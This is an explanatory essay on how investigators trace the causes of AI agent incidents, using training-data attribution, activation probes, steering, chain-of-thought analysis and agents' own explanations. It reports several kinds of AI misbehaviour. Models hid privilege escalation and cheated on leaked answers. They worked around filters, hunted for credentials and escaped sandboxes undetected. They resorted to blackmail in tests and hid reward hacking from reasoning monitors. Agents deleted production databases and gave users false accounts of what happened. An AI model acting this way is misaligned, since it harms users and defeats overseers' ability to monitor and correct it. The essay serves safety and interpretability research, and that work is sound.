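To find where a disposition came from, a developer can search the training records for cases in which the model did the same thing and got a good score. OpenAI did this when it investigated why use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The mentions clustered in the "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for playful language, so the prompt alone might have explained the clustering.

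OpenAI staff used Codex to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to be higher for outputs with those words. The figure should have been about half if the words had no effect on the reward. But those outputs may also have been more playful in other ways, which could explain their higher scores. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing only the creature in each output and scoring it again.

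OpenAI then tracked the mentions over the course of training. They increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, even though the reward applied only with it. OpenAI's explanation is that the habit spread, partly because developers reused model-written answers as examples for later fine-tuning. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

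OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to the prompt in Codex. There is good evidence that the reward favoured goblins, but it is less certain how much of the increase the reward caused, because OpenAI hasn't published mention rates for otherwise identical models trained with and without it.

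Simple searches can also help trace dangerous behaviour to training. Anthropic searched Mythos Preview's training data for key phrases and commands from the model's misbehaviour, and in some cases found data that had reinforced closely related acts. OpenAI also reviewed training runs when it investigated the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Such searches take little work once the records exist, but they find only what investigators think to look for, and outsiders can rarely do them.

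Failing to find the cause of a behaviour in the training data isn't strong evidence that training didn't cause it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) lists sources of misalignment that would leave no visible trace in post-training data. A model may keep a behaviour from pretraining, which Anthropic believes is the root cause of blackmail by Claude models. It may also learn a bad habit from examples that are each harmless but unbalanced as a group. Anthropic checks its training tasks for exploitable rewards before using them and has fixed many, but it hasn't measured how well the check works and knows that the check missed some.

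### Influence functions

Training-data attribution tries to find the responsible examples without knowing in advance what they look like. Its best-known method, the influence function, estimates how the model would have changed if one example had been missing. Call the training example z and the output to be explained z′, for instance the delete command in its context. The loss L measures how badly the model predicts a piece of text. The score is

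influence of z on z′ = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradient ∇L(z) measures how quickly the loss on z changes with each weight. The Hessian H measures how sharply the average training loss curves around the final weights. Removing z from n training examples would shift the weights by about H⁻¹∇L(z)/n, and multiplying that shift by ∇L(z′) gives the change in the loss on z′. The formula drops 1/n, which doesn't affect the ranking. A positive score means that without z, the model would have given z′ a lower probability.

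In a model with two weights, the loss might have a curvature of 2 along the first and 0.5 along the second. If the output's gradient is (1, 1) and two training examples have gradients (0.4, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.4), their dot products with the output's gradient give scores of 0.6 and 0.5. Dividing each term by its curvature gives 0.4/2 + 0.2/0.5 = 0.6 and 0.1/2 + 0.4/0.5 = 0.85, so the second example now ranks first.

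For a model with a billion weights, H would have 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to store or invert. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods that avoid this problem. GradSim leaves out the curvature. TrackStar estimates it from correlations among compressed gradients. K-FAC should be the most faithful in theory. It treats each layer separately and replaces that layer's part of the Hessian with a product of two small matrices (*Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions*, 2026). For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, two matrices of a million entries each replace one with a trillion. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used a refinement of K-FAC to apply influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. It found that an example's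 influence fell almost to zero when the order of its key phrases was reversed.

Even an exact calculation would rest on doubtful assumptions. The formula assumes that training ended at a true minimum of the loss, but developers rarely train networks that far. It also considers one example at a time. If a thousand examples teach the model to look for other logins, removing any one of them barely changes its behaviour.

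Sindlinger and colleagues tested the results of influence functions by retraining. They trained one small model on the full text and another after removing every sentence that contained a certain grammatical construction or supported a certain fact. This let them check whether a behaviour depended on the removed sentences before using influence functions to find them. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average, but they didn't always contain the construction or fact in question. They also cite earlier findings that keyword search was better than influence methods at finding the text behind a fact.

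An investigator should therefore treat a high influence score as a suggestion about which data to test. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites studies finding that estimated influence can correspond only weakly to the effect of actually filtering the data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that, in a dispute, someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their preferred claim about the data. A company that wants to blame a data supplier could do this, so it should report every method it tried.

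### Retraining without the suspect data

A developer can directly test whether particular training data or a particular reward caused a behaviour by retraining the model without it and measuring whether the behaviour goes away. When the suspect is data, the developer also retrains the model without a random set of the same size for comparison, because removing any data could change the model.

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) shows how much the results of attribution and retraining can differ. Nautiyal trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". A few supervised examples introduced the habit, and reinforcement learning then gave extra reward to some attempts that contained the answer. Attribution methods seemed to find the responsible attempts at more than four times the rate of chance. But ranking attempts by gradient size alone,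 which ignores the behaviour, did as well or better in two of three training runs. The results for individual attempts also changed from one run to the next.

Retraining gave a clearer result. In a closely matched earlier set-up, retraining without the attempts that had received extra reward lowered the rate of "QZXBT" answers by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs, while removing the same number of random attempts never changed it. The measurements used only 20 test prompts, so the smallest drop amounts to three answers.

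In the main experiment, the behaviour appeared in 100%, 40% and 70% of answers under identical settings, depending on the random seed. If a developer retrains once without the suspect data and the rate falls from 100% to 40%, the drop may therefore be due to the seed rather than the data. A developer can afford several runs per condition for a small model. For a large commercial model, they would more likely repeat only the last stage of training or use a smaller model, and would then have to argue that the result carries over.

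### Reading the activations

None of this shows what the model computed when it issued the delete command. For each token, a model computes long lists of numbers called activations, and anyone with the weights and the exact transcript can recompute them. One way to interpret activations is with a probe, a small classifier trained on activations from labelled examples. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) used probes to detect an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. Another way is to look for features, which are patterns that an algorithm extracts from activations without labels. Researchers name each feature after the texts in which it is strongest.

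An activation verbalizer is a language model that describes activations in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one together with a second model that rebuilds the activations from the description. The training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction, but does not directly require them to be true.

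Anthropic applied verbalizers and features to incidents involving early versions of Mythos Preview. In one internal coding session, the model lacked permission to edit some files, so it injected self-deleting code into a configuration file that would run with higher privileges. The code included a comment that deleting it would keep later file comparisons clean. As the model ran the clean-up, features for strategic manipulation were active, and the verbalizer described a "cleanup to avoid detection". In another session, the model accidentally ran too broad a search and saw an answer it wasn't supposed to see. No concerning features were active when it wrote the search, but features for cheating became active once the answer appeared. The model then submitted the answer with an artificially wide margin of error.

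Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* took these readings as a sign that the model knew it was breaking rules and lied about it. That is plausible for the leaked answer even without the features, since the model wrote that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight". For the configuration file, the conclusion depends more on the internal readings. Anthropic cautions that verbalizers can make up details, and it gives more credence to concepts that a verbalizer mentions repeatedly across tokens.

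A third case shows that a feature's label can mislead. A safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission into a script, so the model left a place for the user to add it later. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active, but the verbalizer's text suggested that the model considered the workaround legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the act of getting around a check and didn't show that the model thought this was wrong. Whether the model thought so could determine whether the incident counts as a mistake or as misalignment.

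### When an active feature is a cause

A "concealment" feature might be active because the model intends to hide something, or equally because the code resembles malware described in its training data. Anthropic had to discard many transcripts from its own monitoring because a feature was responding to fiction or to a text on the subject. A feature's activity is only correlational evidence about the cause of a behaviour until someone changes the feature and sees the behaviour change.

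*Circuits Updates* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two features related to green that become active on the same token when a model has to name the colour of grass. The texts that activate them look alike. Suppressing one changes the answer from green to red, but suppressing the other has no effect because it mainly affects the numerical codes for colours. Claude Opus 4.7 then had to guess which feature in a group of similar-looking ones would change the answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 from the activating texts alone and 0.355 with more information, including which later features each one connected to. These results are preliminary and cover ten groups of features, but they suggest that even a careful reading of labels is a poor substitute for an experiment.

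In a steering experiment, researchers add a feature's pattern to the model's activations as it runs, or subtract it, and count how often the behaviour occurs. In the configuration-file case, they would restart the session from a point before the model planned its clean-up, suppress the concealment feature and see whether the model still made the code erase itself. They would also need to suppress an unrelated pattern by the same amount to check whether any disturbance would have the same effect. Anthropic reports no steering experiments for either cover-up case.

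In one session, Mythos Preview was asked to sign a code change without the necessary credentials, and it searched the memory of a running program for them. Steering the model by strengthening a feature for unsafe and risky code made it refuse more often, so it searched less. Weakening the feature also reduced the searching, because the model no longer considered that route and used ordinary means instead. An investigator who tried only the stronger setting might have concluded that the feature protects against credential theft.

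The best causal evidence in the system card concerns destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Anthropic restarted real sessions just before the destructive step. Strengthening patterns associated with words like "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model reason less before acting and take more destructive actions, while strengthening patterns for frustration or careful thinking had the opposite effect. In unmodified sessions, the calm patterns were also stronger before destructive steps than before harmless ones. The correlation and the intervention agree, but only on average over many sessions.

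Strengthening a feature shows only whether it can cause a behaviour. In one test, strengthening a "desperation" feature made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail in a scenario where it normally refuses. To show that the feature caused blackmail in a recorded incident, researchers would have to suppress it when rerunning that incident and see blackmail become less common.

Internal evidence has so far revealed less about training. Anthropic struggled to link changes in behaviour during post-training to particular features, partly because a feature's effect on behaviour often changed as training went on. The phrase searches were more informative.

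### The auditing game

Researchers can test whether investigators are able to discover a disposition by planting one in a model. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to exploit errors in the systems that score models during training, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the objective, using features, searches of the data and attempts to provoke the behaviour. The fourth team, which could only query the model, did not find it.

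Only one team was in the weaker position, so a difference in skill could explain part of the result. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the game also can't show which helped more. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues come closer to separating the two with a benchmark in which AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the verbalizer did better than those without it and could succeed without the training data. In both cases the researchers had planted something to find, which makes the task easier than investigating an incident in which the model may simply have misread an address.

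Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Anthropic's investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and makes such work a priority for the company's interpretability team. Anthropic already bases monitors on tools that turn activations into text, but Lindsey doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Some false alarms from a monitor are tolerable because a person checks them, but a report that accuses a model of concealment has no such check. The investigator therefore needs to support the accusation with a steering experiment or independent evidence from behaviour.

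All these tools require access to the weights, which investigators don't always get. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the outside evaluator METR couldn't even query the main model behind the Hugging Face break-in, and that neither METR's report nor OpenAI's mentions anyone examining the model's activations.

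## What the chain of thought shows about causes

Investigators who can't examine a model's activations can still read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before and between its actions, if somebody stored it. This reasoning is better evidence about causes than an explanation the agent gives afterwards. Every token the model writes stays in the prompt and affects the tokens that follow, so only text written before a delete command could have helped to cause it. When the agent explains itself later, it has also seen the damage and the user's complaint, and either can affect what it writes.

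Reasoning written before an action can still mislead. It may omit the real cause, as when an agent follows an instruction on a web page without mentioning the page. It may justify a choice the model had already made. Training can also change what a model writes without improving what it does.

An investigator should first check that the text in the transcript is the reasoning itself. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of the controls that AI companies offer on running models, reports that as of May 2026 OpenAI showed its customers only summaries of the reasoning. Anthropic offered the full text or a summary written by a model, but its Fable and Mythos models left the reasoning out by default. A summary can easily omit an important remark, such as "this address looks like production". The company that lost its orders would need the original text from the developer before inferring anything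 from a missing remark.

### Faithful or monitorable

Reasoning is faithful if it reflects what caused the model's answer or action. It is monitorable if a reader, usually another language model called a monitor, can use it to predict some property of the model's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm.

A chain of thought can be monitorable without being faithful, or the reverse. Suppose an agent writes "the user is in a hurry" whenever it is about to skip an approval step, whether or not the user is. Its reasoning is monitorable, because a monitor that has learned this pattern can predict the skipped approvals very well, but it is unfaithful, because the user's hurry didn't cause them. If another agent recorded its real reasons in a shorthand that no reader could decode, its reasoning would be faithful but useless to a monitor.

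A monitor only has to flag the deletion, but a root-cause investigator has to explain it, and so depends more on the reasoning being faithful. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that even if the reasoning let a monitor answer every yes-or-no question about an agent correctly, that wouldn't be enough for an investigation, because investigators also read the reasoning to find out which questions to ask. Nobody would have thought to ask whether Kimi K2 Thinking was avoiding tedious work if its reasoning hadn't repeatedly mentioned how much work there was.

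A monitor can miss an incident even when the agent's reasoning contained a warning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) treats monitoring as a sequence of five conditions, the last of which is that the monitor catches the harm. That condition can fail because the monitor is weak, because it colludes with the agent or because the agent evades it. When several conditions have failed, the earliest failure shows where monitoring first broke down. An engineer whose monitor let a harmful deletion through should therefore reread the reasoning to check for a warning.

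### The planted-hint test

To test whether reasoning is faithful, researchers need to know a cause in advance. They can plant one and check whether the model mentions it.

Researchers first ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B. They then ask the same question with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model now answers C, the hint probably caused the change. The researchers then check whether the model's reasoning mentions relying on the hint. The disclosure rate is the share of hint-driven answers for which it does.

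Some answers would have changed by chance even without the hint. Suppose researchers ask a model 1,000 four-option questions, then ask them again with a hint that always points to an option the model didn't choose the first time. The model switches to the hinted option 240 times and to one of the other two options 80 times. If random switches are spread evenly across the options, about 40 of the 240 were random, and the hint caused the other 200 or so. If the model mentions the hint in its reasoning in 60 cases, the disclosure rate is 60 out of 200, or about 30%.

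The method comes from *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023). In one version, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example questions whose correct answer was always (A), then asked a new question. The models tended to choose (A) too, and wrote plausible arguments for it. Across 13 reasoning tasks, biases of this kind lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. The researchers reviewed 426 explanations for biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

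Those models wrote out their reasoning only because the prompt asked them to. Chen and colleagues repeated the test on models trained to reason at length before answering (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2025). Across six kinds of hint, the average disclosure rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. One hint presented the answer as information from unauthorised access to a system, which is closer to an agent incident than a professor's opinion is. Claude mentioned that hint 41% of the time and R1 19%.

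In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained models in settings where a planted hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned a high reward. The models learned to choose that answer in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the settings their chain of thought mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

Newer versions of the test measure monitorability instead. In *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which covers 12 models, a monitor reads the reasoning without seeing the final answer and has to detect the planted influence. The influences include answer hints on hard science questions, instructions that reward deliberately wrong answers, and stored facts about the user that might sway the model's advice. A monitor could succeed even if the model never admits to using the hint, for instance because the reasoning jumps to an answwithout support.

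Hint tests are good evidence that a model can leave a cause out of its chain of thought. They are less useful for estimating how often an agent does this during a long job, because a model can copy a hinted answer without working anything out, whereas breaking into a database takes planning.

### When the model has to write it down

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so in a calculation with many dependent steps it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as a person needs paper for long division. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by Korbak and colleagues, argues that models must therefore write out some of their reasoning when a task is hard enough. Serious misbehaviour often involves such tasks. An agent that has to find a credential, get past a filter and hide what it did will probably have to write down at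 least part of the plan.

Experience with coding agents fits this argument. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, reports that GPT-4o detected reward hacking during a training run much better when it could read the agent's reasoning than when it saw only the agent's actions and outputs. The agent often stated explicitly in its reasoning that it intended to subvert the task.

However, a difficult task doesn't guarantee that the chain of thought will show what caused the answer. Chen and colleagues found that models disclosed their use of hints less often on the harder of two question sets. A hint is most useful on a hard question because it lets the model skip reasoning it would otherwise have to write down.

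*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) objects to treating necessity as all or nothing. It distinguishes questions about process (which steps the model took, such as which theorem it used) from questions about influence (why it gave the answer). Root-cause analysis is mostly about influence, but a task may force a model to write out the steps and not the reason. The database agent might need several lines to work out which files could contain a login and how to connect with it. Deciding to use an administrator's credential without permission takes no calculation, so the agent could make that decision without writing about it.

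### How Google's training penalty hid the shortcuts

Even when a model tends to write down its reasons, training can teach it not to. If a grader penalises reasoning that mentions a shortcut, the model avoids the penalty and gets the same reward whether it gives up the shortcut or only stops mentioning it.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty meant for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model. Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Over the course of training, terms associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The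 share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The model was probably cheating more than before, but anyone who tracked only its reasoning would have concluded that it was cheating less than half as much.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the grader no longer had access to the reasoning, and the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. The penalty therefore probably caused the model to stop mentioning them, since longer training alone didn't. But this is only one pair of small runs, and other models may respond more or less strongly. Google cites this result as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

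Developers can also cause this problem without meaning to grade the reasoning. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) traces some of the loss of monitorability to rewards that don't match what the developer wanted. It also cites Drori and colleagues for the concern that rewarding a model's final output can affect its reasoning, because the same weights produce both.

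An investigator should therefore ask the developer whether any grader saw the reasoning during training, and which behaviour it penalised. A customer can't find this out from a transcript, and a regulator can find it out only if the developer hands over its training records.

### Harder to monitor in 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that frontier models were bad at controlling their written reasoning when told to. This was some reassurance, because a model that can't control its reasoning would have trouble hiding a plan there. But Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has better control than any current model, and that nobody noticed when it came out because the benchmark for measuring this control didn't exist yet.

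In December, AISI's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures.

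AISI first measured how hard a maths problem each model could solve without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no model AISI had tested before could solve problems that would take more than about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, but the increase is large, and it weakens the argument from necessity. Models may now be able to carry out plans without writing them down, where earlier models had to write them.

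AISI also told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. These results show that models can omit content when told to, but AISI has no figures on how often they do so without being told.

A third experiment shows how much an investigator can miss when only the actions are available. Models tried to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an agent can reach, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes runs in which it refused, which made up 64% of its runs across the whole test. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped undetected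 in about 16% of all runs there. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complex actions. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards turned off.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, looked for the causes of this trend. They studied two abilities that should make a model harder to monitor: solving problems without written reasoning and controlling what the reasoning contains. Pretrained models got better at solving problems without written reasoning as they got better at predicting text, and some changes in architecture also helped. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written data could increase models' control over their reasoning. Since developers want better pretraining for other reasons, Wang and colleagues expect more capable models to be harder to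 monitor through their reasoning.

They call both abilities imperfect proxies. *The First Few Tokens Matter* gives a reason for caution about the second, because the relationship between control and monitorability across its 12 models depended on which kind of control researchers asked for and what the monitor had to detect. For example, a monitor may still easily catch a model using a hint even if the model can avoid a certain word in its reasoning.

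A disclosure rate measured on one model is weak evidence of its successor's rate. Investigators cannot use results from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to decide what it means when a transcript from Claude Mythos 5.2 doesn't mention a possible cause.

### Testing one sentence

Suppose the database agent wrote "Asking the developer would delay the clean-up" shortly before it connected to production. This looks like a motive. To test whether the sentence contributed to the deletion, an engineer resamples the run from the point just before it. Some of the continuations will make the same point in the next sentence, and others will say something else. The effect of the sentence is

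P(deletion | same point made) − P(deletion | something else written)

All the continuations start from the same text, and only chance determines which sentence the model writes next, so the comparison works like a randomised trial.

The figures below are invented, and each row is based on 200 continuations.

| Sentence | Deletions when the model makes the same point | Deletions when it writes something else |
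|---|---|---|
| "Asking the developer would delay the clean-up" | 84 of 120 (70%) | 52 of 80 (65%) |
| "The old configuration file may contain another login" | 70 of 100 (70%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |

The remark about delay makes a difference of 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −8 to 18, so it may have had no effect. The remark about the configuration file makes a difference of 50 points. An investigator who read only the transcript would probably have chosen the remark about delay as the explanation, because it sounds like a reason.

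The engineer could also delete a sentence and let the model continue from the gap, but the model may make the same point again later. The deletion then seems to have no effect, just as when someone removes one of two copies of a credential. In *Thought Branches*, Macar and colleagues (2025) addressed this by resampling each time the idea came back. They found that important planning statements were hard to remove but had large effects once they were gone.

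Engineers sometimes write a replacement sentence themselves. This is quicker, but the model must then continue from words it might never have produced. Macar and colleagues found that such edits had smaller and less stable effects than sentences resampled from the model.

Macar and colleagues' blackmail result also came from resampling. Replacing the sentences about self-preservation barely changed the blackmail rate, but this doesn't quite show that self-preservation played no part. Those sentences may have accurately reported something the model had already computed, in which case replacing them would leave the cause in place. To test this, researchers would have to change the threat itself, for example by telling the model that nobody plans to shut it down, or suppress the relevant activations.

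Testing single sentences can also miss a cause that is spread across many of them. Macar and colleagues studied hints that changed a model's answer without being mentioned in its reasoning. The hints influenced the reasoning a little at a time, and the influence persisted after the researchers removed the hint partway through. If a misleading comment in a file affected the database agent in this way, no single sentence would stand out, and the engineer would have to rerun the agent from the start without the comment. Such gradual bias also matters in Claude's cybersecurity incidents.

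### What an admission and a silence are worth

Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 20% chance that an agent knew it was breaking a rule, and then finds that its reasoning doesn't mention the rule. An agent that didn't know wouldn't have mentioned it either, so the likelihood ratio is the share of knowing agents that don't mention the rule. Nobody has measured that share for most models. The rates from Google's training run and from the hint tests give an idea of the range, although using a hint isn't the same as breaking a rule.

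| Source of the rate | Cases with no mention | Probability of knowledge after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Google's run, start of training | 11.2% | 2.7% |
| Google's run, end of training | 36.4% | 8.3% |
| Hint tests, DeepSeek R1 | 61% | 13% |
| Hint tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75% | 16% |

If the chain of thought doesn't mention a suspected cause, that omission is fairly good evidence against the cause in the first row, but hardly any evidence in the last. An investigator who doesn't know which row applies to the model should give the omission little weight.

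A developer could narrow the range with a version of the hint test. The developer could state the rule in a file that the agent has to read, run the task many times, and count how often the agent breaks the rule without mentioning it. In some of those runs the agent will have read the file without registering the rule, so the count would overstate how often agents stay silent about a rule they know.

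An explicit statement is much stronger evidence. Suppose the database agent wrote, "This is the production server and I'm not supposed to touch it, but the login works." An agent that had mistaken production for the test database would almost never write that. If 1% of mistaken agents wrote it and 25% of agents that knew did, the likelihood ratio would be 25, and the probability that the agent knew would rise from 20% to 86%. Even if training had made agents less likely to reveal what they knew, and only 10% of those that knew wrote it, the probability would still rise to 71%.

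A statement in the chain of thought is evidence of a cause only if it concerns the action that followed. Models often consider an option and then reject it, and a monitor that searches for alarming phrases will also flag those passages. In a test, a model may also write that it will break a rule because it thinks the scenario is a game, as Gemini models sometimes did.

Such a statement is evidence of what the agent knew, but only weak evidence of why it went ahead. If the agent wrote that it recognised the production server, the company can stop looking for a mislabelled address. But the company would still have to replay the run to learn whether the agent continued because of an instruction to finish the job, a habit from training, or something it read in the old configuration file.

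## What the agent's own explanation afterwards is worth

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that handles reservations and payments for car rental businesses. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, made a single call to the cloud provider Railway, and the database and its backups were gone within nine seconds. When the founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the safety rules it had broken. Live Science took the title of its article, *'I violated every principle I was given'*, from that reply.

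An agent made by Replit had done something similar in July 2025, when it deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin during a freeze on code changes. It explained that it had panicked. It also told Lemkin that restoring the earlier version wouldn't work, but the restoration succeeded.

The agent writes its explanation after the damage, so the explanation's value as evidence depends on whether the model can still access whatever caused the deletion. Such explanations are persuasive because they sound like testimony from the only witness.

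### What is left once you have the transcript

*Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the PocketOS agent used an API token, a kind of password for programs, that it had found in an unrelated file. An investigator with the transcript and the provider's records could check almost everything in the agent's account without questioning the agent.

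| Claim | Where an investigator can check it | What the agent's word adds |
|---|---|---|
| One call deleted the database and the backups | The provider's record of the call | Nothing |
| The token came from an unrelated file | The transcript and the file | Nothing |
| The agent had rules against this | The prompt | Nothing |
| It didn't verify what the call would delete | The steps before the call | Nothing |
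| It was guessing, or it knew it was breaking the rules | Perhaps the chain of thought, if somebody stored it | Possibly a lot |

The last row determines whether the deletion was a mistake or misalignment, and the agent's words support both readings. "Guessing" describes a mistake, while violating every principle sounds more like an agent that had the rules in mind and went ahead anyway. A model reading the transcript for the first time could have written either phrase, because the transcript lists rules and shows no sign of a check.

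The answer also depends on the question, and an agent asked why it did something will probably talk about itself. Crane mostly blamed other parties, and wrote of systemic failures at two vendors in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, his post as copied to a FreeBSD forum. But the confession was what spread. In PC Gamer's headline, listed in the AI Incident Database, the agent "cheerfully" admits its guilt.

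OpenAI's explanation of a similar problem in July 2026 was more useful. GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files, and staff investigated a handful of reports. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Thibault Sottiaux said this was most common when users gave the agent full access without a sandbox and the model tried to redefine the variable that holds the home directory's location, intending to use that variable for temporary files. He said the model then deleted the real home directory by mistake. Engineers can change each of those conditions and see whether the deletions stop. Sottiaux also called the deletion an "honest mistake", which is plausible, but the conditions alone don't establish it.

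An agent's failure to mention an error afterwards is no more reliable as evidence than a confession. In *CRITICAL*, a bug report on Cursor's forum, a user described an agent that deleted a file after the user asked a purely theoretical question. The agent acknowledged the error in its reasoning log but didn't tell the user. Nobody has confirmed the report.

### What the answering model has to go on

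When a user asks "Why did you delete that?", the scaffold normally sends the model the whole conversation with the question added at the end. The same weights process the same text, so the model has activations for every earlier token, including those just before the delete command. It can use them through attention, the mechanism that lets a model use earlier tokens when it writes the next one, so a truthful explanation based on them is possible in principle. But the model could also produce a plausible answer from the words of the transcript alone.

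It often has less than that. The scaffold may have condensed the history or dropped the reasoning, as the Claude Code bug of spring 2026 did. The user may have pasted a log into a new session, or the provider may have updated the weights in the meantime.

In December 2025, a user who had lost most of the files on a Mac showed Claude the log of the Claude Code session responsible. Claude's reply, quoted in Willison (2025), correctly identified a deletion command that ended in "~/", which refers to the user's entire home directory. This was helpful, but any competent reader of the log could have found it. Claude also called the agent "the Claude Code instance", as though describing somebody else. It was guessing at intent, as an outsider would, when it said the instance had included those characters "accidentally".

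### The human precedent

People also give inaccurate explanations of their own choices. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right more than three times as often as the one on the far left. Asked for their reasons, they cited things like the quality of the knit. Nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

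Nisbett and Wilson also found that people's explanations of their own behaviour were much like the guesses of observers who had only heard a description of the situation. They concluded that people often explain themselves by applying common theories about why anyone would act that way. Such an explanation can be correct, since common theories often are, but a stranger's guess would be correct for the same reason.

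Psychologists could never set a thought in somebody's head and check whether the person reported it. With a language model, researchers can.

### Four conditions for introspection

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions that a model's description of its own state must meet to count as introspection. Suppose the agent that lost the company's orders wrote afterwards, "I took it for the test server."

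- Accuracy means that the description is true. The model did represent the server as the test server when it sent the command.
- Grounding means that the description depends on the state it describes. If the model had recognised production, it would have written something else.
- Internality means that this dependence doesn't run through the model's own output. If the model worked out its mistake by rereading its commands, it was only a reader of the log.
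- Metacognitive representation means that the model registered the fact about its own state before putting it into words. A model that has an urge to write "test server" and simply writes it hasn't noticed anything about itself.

An apology can easily be accurate and still fail the other three criteria. Lindsey gives the example of a model that describes itself as a transformer-based language model. The description is true, but the model writes it because of its training, without inspecting anything.

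*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes a looser standard, under which a self-report counts as introspection if it draws on the model's internal activity at the time to give insight into how the model works. The stricter conditions are more useful for an incident, because the company wants to know whether the agent's account contains anything its engineers couldn't have got from the log.

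### Injecting a thought

To test grounding, Lindsey put known states into Claude models and asked about them. The method, concept injection, is a form of steering. Researchers record the model's activations when it reads "Tell me about bread" and subtract the average for other words. The result is a list of numbers, v, that roughly stands for bread. They then start an unrelated conversation and add v to the activations h in one layer, with a strength α:

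h′ = h + αv

Researchers told the model that they might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one. At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. None of the production models gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection. Opus 4.1 also had to report the injection before it mentioned the concept, so it couldn't have noticed by reading its own answer.

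Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. A report of an injected thought is therefore at least six or seven times as likely when there is one as when there isn't, so it is decent evidence. A denial has a likelihood ratio of about 0.8, so it is almost no evidence that nothing was injected.

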